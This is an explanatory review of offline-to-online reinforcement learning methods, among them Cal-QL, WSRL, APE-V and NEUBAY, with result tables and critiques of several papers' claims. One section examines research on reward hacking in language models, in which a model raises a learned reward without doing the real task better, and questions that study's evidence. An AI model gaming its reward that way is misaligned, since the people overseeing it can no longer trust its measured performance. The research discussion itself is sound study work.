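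This spiral is hard to notice from the usual training statistics. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Cal-QL, a method designed for this purpose, with offline data as 0 to 25% of each batch. The less offline data they kept, the more the critic's error on that data grew, while its error on the new data stayed small in every case.

An imitation term can stall progress without causing a drop in performance. In the one-state example of the imitation ceiling, the best action was 0, the recorded actions averaged 2, and the policy settled at 1. If half of each batch now comes from the policy's own recent actions and half from the old data, the policy settles at 0.67 and never reaches 0. With new data only, the term pulls the policy towards its own recent behaviour, which slows progress but doesn't stop it. The action falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25 and so on as the data catch up.

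*Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, a blog post, argues that actions outside the dataset are uncertain rather than bad, and that giving them almost no probability limits what later training can discover. If a policy takes a useful action once in 10,000 visits to a state, online learning will need about 10,000 visits to see it once, compared with about 20 if the probability is 5%.

### Selecting old data and correcting the scale

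*Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) reduces the change in data between offline and online training by choosing which old transitions to reuse. A network estimates a ratio w(s,a), which is high for state-action pairs that are more common in the new data than in the old. Each transition's sampling priority is w divided by the average w over the offline data. If that average is 0.5, a recorded hop that resembles the current policy's hops, with w = 2, gets a priority of 4, and a recorded fall with w = 0.1 gets 0.2, so the hop is sampled 20 times as often. The agent also uses an ensemble of pessimistic critics, so its estimates for unfamiliar actions depend less on any one network's errors.

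Cal-QL, which Nakamoto and colleagues developed from CQL, addresses the scale of the values by no longer pushing a value down once it reaches that of a reference policy, such as the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy in the gait example earns 50, the good gait keeps a value of at least about 50, and the policy no longer switches to the clumsy one at 40. In the kitchen test without old data, Cal-QL's performance also dropped at first but recovered. It still struggled to improve on its offline level, because a correct scale doesn't prevent errors in states that the offline data never covered.

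### Loosening the imitation term

In *Improving TD3-BC*, Beeson and Montana (2022) weaken the imitation term as fine-tuning proceeds. They use the offline policy to collect 5,000 steps in a new buffer, which contains no offline data. They then train the policy and critic for another 245,000 steps while reducing the weight on imitation from 0.4 to 0.2. The starting weight of 0.4 is equivalent to the usual α of 2.5, which multiplies the Q-value term instead.

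They also weaken the imitation term before any online training. After the usual million updates, they freeze the critic and train only the policy for another 250,000 updates, with the imitation weight cut to a fifth on most datasets. The table gives normalised scores on v2 data, averaged over five seeds. The last row covers the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data for all three walkers.

| Dataset | TD3+BC | Loosened offline | Fine-tuned online | Both |
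|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 56.6 | 100.1 | 93.7 | 102.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 55.2 | 100.5 | 102.8 | 103.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 48.5 | 55.3 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| Average of nine | 74.9 | 87.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |

The Hopper results help explain why TD3+BC scored low on that robot. Retuning by Tarasov and colleagues had barely helped on the medium data, which suggested a poor critic. Yet TD3+BC reached 100.1 with its critic frozen. The critic was apparently good enough by the end of training, but strong imitation was necessary to train it and weak imitation was necessary for the policy to benefit from it, so no single setting works for both. On HalfCheetah, weakening the imitation term offline added only seven points, and the larger gain came only with new data.

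Fine-tuning was mostly stable, with few sudden drops in performance. On Hopper's medium-expert data, however, performance took nearly the whole run to settle. Beeson and Montana acknowledge that even occasional drops may be unacceptable in high-risk settings. They tested only tasks with frequent rewards. The offline step was also sensitive to how far they cut the weight, especially on medium-expert data. Mao and colleagues also report strong fine-tuning results for DMG, which they attribute to its flexible limits on generalisation.

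### Dropping pessimism once new data arrive

RLPD, which Ball and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips offline training. It starts an ordinary online algorithm from random weights and takes half of each batch from the offline data and half from new experience. Zhou and colleagues found that RLPD clearly outperformed Cal-QL in three environments, even though Cal-QL started with a pre-trained policy and critic. This suggests either that pre-training has little value or that the usual fine-tuning methods fail to use it well.

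Zhou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning wastes it. Their method, Warm-start RL (WSRL), starts with a policy and critic from any offline algorithm, usually Cal-QL, and discards the offline dataset. It then does the following:

1. Run the frozen offline policy for 5,000 steps and store the results in an empty buffer.
2. Train with SAC from then on, using ten critics and four updates per step, with no pessimistic term or behaviour constraint.

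The first step gives the critic examples of what the policy encounters before any updates change the policy. This interrupts the downward spiral because the early targets no longer depend on a handful of unfamiliar transitions. Without the warm-up, WSRL did worse or varied much more between runs in three environments. Starting the buffer with 5,000 transitions from the offline dataset worked less well than starting it with 5,000 from the policy itself.

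When no method kept the old data, WSRL learned faster and reached higher final performance on seven tasks than methods based on CQL, IQL and Cal-QL. It also usually beat Cal-QL and RLPD when those methods kept the full dataset. Replacing SAC with Cal-QL in the second step slowed learning considerably, even with the same starting point and warm-up. Pessimism was no longer needed at that stage because new data could correct overestimates.

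The pre-trained critic was most useful in AntMaze, where the offline data cover the maze broadly. In some other domains it added no benefit, and most of the advantage came from the pre-trained policy. WSRL's performance still drops at first on some tasks, but it recovers quickly.

Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL on a real robot arm inserting a block with pegs into a frame. They had about 17,000 recorded transitions from an earlier online training run. The offline policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and seven minutes of online training, WSRL succeeded in all 20. SERL, a robot learning system based on RLPD, had the same recorded data in its buffer and succeeded in none after 50 minutes. It often drifted into unfamiliar positions and stopped there.

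This is a single task, and the offline policy was already fairly competent. A worse policy would have filled the buffer with failures. A missed insertion in the peg task also wastes only a few seconds. WSRL removes the safeguard when the agent starts acting on its own, which makes sense only where its first mistakes do little harm.

### A claimed paradox in language models

Language models can go through a similar sequence. Developers train a model offline on recorded preferences between responses and may then train it online against a learned reward model, which scores new responses. The online phase risks reward hacking, the counterpart of model exploitation, in which the language model raises its learned reward without doing the real task better. In the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that more conservative offline training makes reward hacking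 worse.

Sahoo and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-14B using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and a coefficient β controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. DPO is therefore conservative because it constrains behaviour, and it doesn't estimate uncertainty. They used three values of β, then trained each version online on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The online reward was the average score from three smaller models trained on general preference data, and they measured the share of correct answers separately.

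To measure the damage, they divided the learned reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. They summed this gap over the steps of the run where it was positive.

| β | Damage | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage rises with β, but Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs, and three values in random order would be in increasing order one time in six. This evidence is too weak to support the p < 0.05 they give.

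The damage measure itself may have produced the pattern. The gap was negative for most of the run, meaning that true accuracy had grown more, relative to its start, than the learned reward had. (Sahoo and colleagues instead interpret this as the learned reward overestimating performance.) For the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, which a starting accuracy of zero would explain. The formula adds a constant of about 0.00000012 to avoid division by zero, so a model with no correct answers in its first batch and 36% in a later one would get a gap of roughly −3 million. Every step with such a gap counts as zero damage, so the least conservative model's low score may be the result of a bad first batch.

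The proposed explanation fits the measurements poorly. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β narrows the range of responses, which pushes them away from the reward models' training data and makes the reward easier to exploit. But the entropy of the responses, a measure of their variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three models. The proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with β, but the proposition it is meant to prove is that entropy falls. Responses from the most conservative model were also closer to the reward models' training data. Only the rise in disagreement among the reward models supports the explanation.

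Raising β also strengthened a penalty in the online phase for departing from the offline model, so the results can't separate the effects of the two phases. A proper test of the claim would need several runs per setting, the same online penalty throughout and a direct comparison of final accuracy. The idea remains plausible, since a narrow policy gives later training less varied data, but this experiment is little evidence for it.

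Whatever caused the damage, the online phase was not pessimistic about the reward, since it maximised the average score of the three reward models with no penalty for disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* applies pessimism to the reward in a simpler setting, where a language model generates N responses and a reward model picks the best. With ordinary scoring, accuracy can rise and then fall as N grows, because a larger pool contains more responses that the reward model overrates. Picking the response with the highest lower bound on its reward kept accuracy on GSM8K rising with N.

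## Policies that adapt to uncertainty instead of avoiding it

The pessimistic policies described so far choose each action from the current state alone. If Hopper pushes too hard at landing and barely stays upright, the policy will push just as hard the next time it lands in the same state. A policy with memory could change its behaviour after the first bad landing. The Bayesian approach to offline reinforcement learning trains such a policy, using a probability distribution over the environments that could have produced the dataset. Training seeks the best average return across these environments, taking into account that the policy will learn more about its own environment as it acts. Unlike in fine-tuning, the network's weights stay fixed after training, and only the policy's memory changes, resetting at the start of each episode.

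### Memory and attitude to risk

A Bayesian policy differs from the usual pessimistic one in its memory and in how it handles risk. A small example separates these two differences. An agent faces two doors and has two attempts. One door hides a reward of 10, and opening the wrong door gives a reward of −c. The agent can also take a safe exit with a reward of 3. Based on the data, it believes with probability 0.9 that the prize is behind door A. The table gives each plan's average return under that belief and its expected return if the prize is behind the door that is worse for that plan.

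| Plan | Average, c = 1 | Worse door, c = 1 | Average, c = 20 | Worse door, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A, then A again | 8.8 | −2 | 5 | −40 |
| A, then B if A was wrong | 9.9 | 9 | 8 | −10 |
| Random door, then the other | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |

At c = 1, trying A and then B yields 9.9 on average and at least 9, so a pessimist with memory tries the doors, as a Bayesian does. Without memory, the pessimist can only repeat the same choice. Its worst case is then −2 if it picks a door and 3 if it exits, so its lack of memory leads it to exit.

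At c = 20, the Bayesian and the pessimist choose differently even with memory. The Bayesian tries A, for an average return of 8. The pessimist exits, because trying A and then B can end at −10, and even randomising the first door guarantees an expected return of 0, less than exiting gives. With these beliefs, the pessimist stops trying doors once c exceeds 14, and the Bayesian once it exceeds 70.

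### A belief over environments

The standard statement of the Bayesian case comes from Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. Before seeing any data, each possible environment M has a prior probability P(M). The dataset D changes this to

P(M|D) ∝ P(M) × P(D|M)

and the aim is to maximise the policy's return averaged over environments drawn from P(M|D). Environments that differ only in what unrecorded actions do fit the data equally well, so all of them keep their share of the probability.

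Maximising this average is equivalent to playing a game in which each episode takes place in an environment drawn from P(M|D) and the agent does not know which one. The real agent, by contrast, only ever acts in one environment. A decision process with a hidden part is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Ghosh and colleagues call this game an epistemic POMDP because a lack of data hides the environment.

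After each step, the agent can update its belief:

new weight of M ∝ old weight of M × probability M gave to the observed reward and next state

Suppose half the weight is on environments where a hard push makes Hopper fall 80% of the time, and half on environments where it does so 10% of the time. If Hopper pushes hard once and stays up, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.9, or 18% and 82%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that some optimal policy depends on the history only through the current state and these weights.

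They also prove that a policy without memory can do far worse than one with memory. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, n steps from either end, and loses 1 at every step until it finds the exit. The exit is equally likely to be at either end, and the data don't cover either end. With memory, the agent can walk n steps to the right and, if it finds no exit, 2n steps back to the left, so its return is −n or −3n and averages −2n. A memoryless policy has to move partly at random, because one that always goes right never gets out if the exit is on the left. Its average return is at most −n²/2. For n = 100, this is −5,000 or worse, compared with −200 with memory.

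As in the two-door example with c = 1, the gain comes from memory rather than averaging, because a pessimistic agent with memory would also walk to one end and then the other.

### An ensemble of critics as the belief

Nobody can compute P(M|D) for a realistic robot. APE-V, an algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues, approximates it with a weighted ensemble of critics, each of which estimates values in one possible environment. The weights start out equal. The policy takes the state and the weights as input and learns to maximise the weighted average of the critics' values. Training uses many random sets of weights so that the policy can respond to any later belief about the environment.

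Critics do not predict the next state, so they give no probability for the observed step. APE-V instead multiplies each critic's weight by exp(−δ²), where δ is the gap between the critic's value before the step and its target after it. If two critics start with equal weights and have gaps of 0.1 and 1.5, their new weights are about 90% and 10%. This is a rough substitute for the true update, because a critic that makes the same mistake before and after the step keeps its weight.

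The clearest test was a version of the door problem. A room has four doors, and a photograph of an aeroplane, car, ship or truck indicates which one is unlocked. The agent has 50 steps to get out. A memoryless policy that misclassifies the photograph keeps trying the same locked door, while APE-V tries a different one. APE-V often succeeded even when only one of its five critics had classified the photograph correctly. It also tended to check nearby doors first instead of strictly following the order of probability, which saves steps.

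A pessimistic ensemble did worse on this task than a single critic. When one critic assigned a high value to going right and another to going up, the lower bound was low for both directions. Both critics assigned a middling value to standing still, so the agent often stayed where it was without trying any door.

The gains were smaller on mazes from Procgen. After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones, compared with 23% for a pessimistic version. After training on 1,000, APE-V solved 79% and the pessimistic version 75%, each with a standard deviation of 4 points over four seeds.

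On D4RL, Ghosh and colleagues trained each APE-V critic with SAC-N, so APE-V kept SAC-N's pessimism and added memory. APE-V averaged 81.1 over the five medium and medium-replay datasets in their main comparison, compared with 80.0 for SAC-N. They call the improvement relatively minor and suggest that there are rarely several distinct hypotheses to choose between in these datasets.

### From MAPLE to NEUBAY

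An ensemble of dynamics models is a more direct way to represent possible environments. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* (2018) had already trained a policy to adapt to each member of such an ensemble, to make learning robust to errors in the models. MAPLE, which Chen, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Offline Model-Based Adaptable Policy Learning* (2021), brought the idea to offline learning. It uses rollouts from an ensemble to train a recurrent policy, a network that carries forward a summary of earlier steps. The policy can use the first few steps to identify which model it is in and adjust its behaviour.

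MAPLE is still pessimistic. According to Ni and colleagues, it penalizes uncertainty and limits rollouts to at most 20 steps. It also stores the policy's memory states and reuses them after the network has changed, when the states no longer represent quite the same thing. Even with 142 models instead of its default 14, MAPLE averages 61.3 on the 12 D4RL walker datasets in the scores that Ni and colleagues list, while a retuned MOPO averages 70.3. MAPLE does better than MOPO on NeoRL, a benchmark with similar robots whose data come from more deterministic policies. It averages 38.0 on six datasets there, and MOPO averages 26.9.

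Ni and colleagues proposed NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", in place of these compromises. It has no uncertainty penalty and trains a policy with memory on rollouts that can last most of an episode.

A two-armed bandit illustrates how a policy can adapt to uncertainty. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls of one arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, and no pulls of the other. After training, the predictions of an ensemble of reward models differ roughly ten times as much for the unrecorded arm as for the recorded one. An agent trained with a large enough penalty on uncertainty always pulls the recorded arm, while an agent trained without a penalty learns to test the other arm and then commit to the better of the two.

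Suppose five pulls are enough to decide and the agent has 100 in all. Testing the new arm lowers the expected total reward from 50 to about 47.6 if the arm gives a reward 1% of the time, but raises it to 99 if the arm gives one 99% of the time. The experiment showed the same asymmetry, with a small loss when the new arm was worse and a large gain when it was much better. The gain depends on having many pulls left after the test.

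### A theorem that promises more than it proves

Ni and colleagues try to turn the bandit result into a theorem about when the Bayesian approach wins. For a policy π and a possible model m, they define

C(π,m) = (average squared error of m where π goes) / (average squared error of m on the data)

where the error is the total variation distance from the true environment, and "where π goes" means the state-action pairs that π visits in m. The pessimist's coverage ratio, C(π), is the largest value over all plausible models. The Bayesian ratio, C_B(π), averages the numerator and the denominator over the belief before dividing. A single model that is perfect on the data and wrong elsewhere makes C(π) infinite, while C_B(π) can stay finite. For any one policy, C_B is never larger than C, provided that both use the same set of models.

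Let π_B be the Bayesian policy, π_R the pessimistic one and π* the optimal one. The theorem states that for any γ above 1/2, there are a dataset, a set of models and a belief for which, with some positive probability,

J(π_B) − J(π_R) > K × [√C(π_R) − √(larger of C_B(π*) and C_B(π_B))]

Here J is the return in the true environment, and K is a positive factor that shrinks as 1/√N with the number of samples N and grows as 1/(1 − γ)². The proof uses the difference between an upper bound on the Bayesian policy's loss and a lower bound on the pessimistic policy's loss. Ni and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian policy does better whenever the bracketed term is positive, which they associate with small datasets and poor coverage.

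The proof constructs a bandit with two possible models, which agree on one arm and disagree on whether the other is slightly better or slightly worse. The pessimistic policy π_R only pulls the arm on which the models agree. By the definition above, C(π_R) is then 0 and the bracket is negative, so the inequality allows the pessimistic policy to do better. The proof also divides by C(π_R), so in this example it divides by zero.

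Part of the claim follows more simply from the definition of the Bayesian policy, which maximizes average return under its belief. If that belief is right, no other policy does better on average. A pessimistic policy can still do better in a particular environment. The proof assumes that the neglected arm is the better one, and if it were the worse one, the pessimistic policy's choice would be optimal.

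### Why NEUBAY needs long rollouts

Removing the penalty brings back runaway value estimates. A rollout ends in a state whose value the critic has to guess, and if that state is at the edge of reach, no update corrects the guess. For a rollout of H steps, the target for the starting state is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H × (critic's value at the end)

An error in the critic's value estimate at the end of an H-step rollout is multiplied by γ^H in the target for the first state. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 50 adds 47.5 to the target after five steps, 6.7 after 200 and 0.3 after 500. Longer rollouts therefore make the target depend less on the critic's estimate and more on the rewards the model predicts.

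The drawback of this approach is compounding model error, which NEUBAY limits in two ways. It truncates a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the dataset. It also applies layer normalisation inside the models, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so the total movement grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. The predictions can still be wrong, but normalisation makes a large practical difference. In a HalfCheetah test without it, the predicted states grew uncontrollably after about ten steps.

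In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues lowered the disagreement threshold to shorten rollouts to roughly one to ten steps, about the length of MOPO's, scores fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets, and the critic's estimates rose far above the policies' actual returns.

Non-Bayesian methods can also use long rollouts. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a dynamics model for simulating whole episodes, and Ni and colleagues note that it achieved strong results when combined with an uncertainty penalty. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues) uses a model that predicts the state after a whole sequence of actions. With five actions at a time, a 100-step rollout needs 20 predictions instead of 100.

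NEUBAY trains 128 networks and keeps the 100 that best predict held-out data. It uses one network for the whole rollout, whereas MOPO switches between networks at every step. Adaptation requires a fixed network, because if the environment changed at every step, nothing the policy learned about it would help later. The policy and critic have separate recurrent networks that take the history of states, actions and rewards as input and can retain information for an entire episode. They don't compute explicit weights for the 100 models, so any belief about which model is in use is implicit in their memory.

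### Results against pessimistic methods

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. The table compares its averages with those of the best pessimistic method they list for each benchmark. Adroit consists of manipulation tasks with up to 28 action dimensions. LEQ is a model-based method that trains its critic towards the lower end of the possible returns.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
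|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walkers | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL walkers | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| D4RL Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 35.2 (ReBRAC) |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY has the highest average on none of the four. It set new best scores on seven individual datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Some of its scores vary widely between seeds, as the standard deviations after ± show:

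| Dataset | MOBILE | VIPO | NEUBAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 39.3 | 42.5 | 37.0 ± 3.3 |
| Hopper, random | 31.9 | 33.4 | 24.5 ± 28.5 |
| Walker2d, random | 17.9 | 20.0 | 34.1 ± 6.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 107.7 | 54.2 ± 7.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 93.1 | 106.4 ± 23.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 109.6 | 110.6 ± 0.7 |

NEUBAY's average scores show no clear advantage on low-quality data, where the bandit example suggests it should do best. Ni and colleagues count it among the best methods on five of 11 low-quality datasets. On the three random datasets above, NEUBAY averages 31.9 and VIPO 32.0. On NeoRL's three low-quality datasets, NEUBAY averages 42.4 and VIPO 52.3.

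It does better on medium-quality data with moderate coverage, where it is among the best methods on five of seven datasets. On medium-quality data with narrow coverage, it is among the best on three of 15. In the large AntMaze tasks, it scored almost nothing with any setting. Ni and colleagues attribute the AntMaze results to narrow data, contacts that are hard to model and a reward that comes only at the goal.

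They chose the memory's learning rate and the share of real data separately for each dataset by running policies in the true environment. Many of the competing methods were tuned in a similar way.

### What memory and neutrality contribute

Further experiments changed one part of NEUBAY at a time to separate the effect of memory from that of attitude to risk, as the door example did. Each penalty is a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement, divided by the average disagreement on the dataset. The Adroit and AntMaze rows omit datasets where every setting scored close to zero.

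| Benchmark | NEUBAY | No memory | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 5 | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walkers | 80.1 | 75.8 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 65.9 |
| NeoRL walkers | 64.7 | 66.8 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 59.8 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 36.4 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 28.8 |

Memory matters little on the walking tasks, and on NeoRL the version without it scores slightly higher. Most of NEUBAY's strength on these tasks must come from its models and long rollouts, since a policy without memory cannot adapt. In AntMaze, the agent has some success with memory and almost none without it, possibly because it cannot observe the goal's exact position and has to learn about it during the episode.

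A mild penalty does not change the D4RL average, because gains on some datasets cancel out losses on others. With a suitable penalty, the score rises from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper's medium data and from 24.5 to 48.2 on its random data. The best penalty differs between datasets, so removing it everywhere lowers the score on some of them as much as a badly chosen penalty does on others.

### Is the ensemble a good enough belief?

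The averages are only as accurate as the belief used to compute them. If all 100 networks make the same wrong prediction about the hard push, training won't teach the policy to test the push cautiously or to recover when the outcome differs from the prediction. Increasing the ensemble from five networks to 100 raised the average D4RL score by 14 points, which suggests that a more varied belief helps, but adding networks will not reveal an error that they all share.

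The rule for stopping rollouts can also keep the agent from learning to adapt where it is most uncertain. In the bandit experiment, the models disagreed ten times more about the unrecorded arm than about the recorded one. The experiment did not use the stopping rule that NEUBAY applies to robots. Under that rule, a rollout would end as soon as the agent pulled the new arm, so the agent would never practise using what it had learned. On robots, NEUBAY can learn to adapt where its models disagree moderately, but for the most uncertain actions it again depends on the critic's estimate. Ni and colleagues suggest improving the world models and the uncertainty estimates, since either improvement would let the agent explore further in simulation.

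### Computing cost

On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, training the models took about six hours per seed and training the policy took another 4.4, with three seeds running at once on one graphics card. TD3+BC took 39 minutes in its original test, though on different hardware. The models need training only once per seed, so trying another setting takes only the 4.4 hours. Simulating the long rollouts adds little time, because the graphics card runs 100 of them in parallel in about five seconds. Ten hours of computation is minor for a robot that will work for years, and the need for real trials to choose the settings is a bigger obstacle.

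### Trials that cannot be undone

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate adaptation with a driver who tries a promising side street and returns to the main road if it is blocked. The plan works because the driver can turn back. Suppose opening a wrong door also ends the episode in the door example with c = 20. Memory is then useless, because the agent can't act on what it has learned. Trying A still averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the Bayesian agent tries it, and one time in ten it suffers a loss it can't recover from.

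Errors in the belief also do more damage when the agent has only one attempt. If the prize is really behind A only 70% of the time, trying A averages 1, and the agent should have taken the exit. With a second attempt, the same error would have been harmless, because trying A and then B would still average 4.

A Bayesian can reply that the reward should reflect the full harm. With a loss of 100 for the wrong door, trying A averages −1, and the Bayesian exits too. This works if someone can quantify the harm and the belief assigns it roughly the right probability, but a fixed dataset may contain no examples of the worst outcomes. Ni and colleagues accept that safety-critical applications may need the uncertainty penalty back. In that case, the policy can keep its memory and still try actions where mistakes would be tolerable, as the pessimist can at c = 1.
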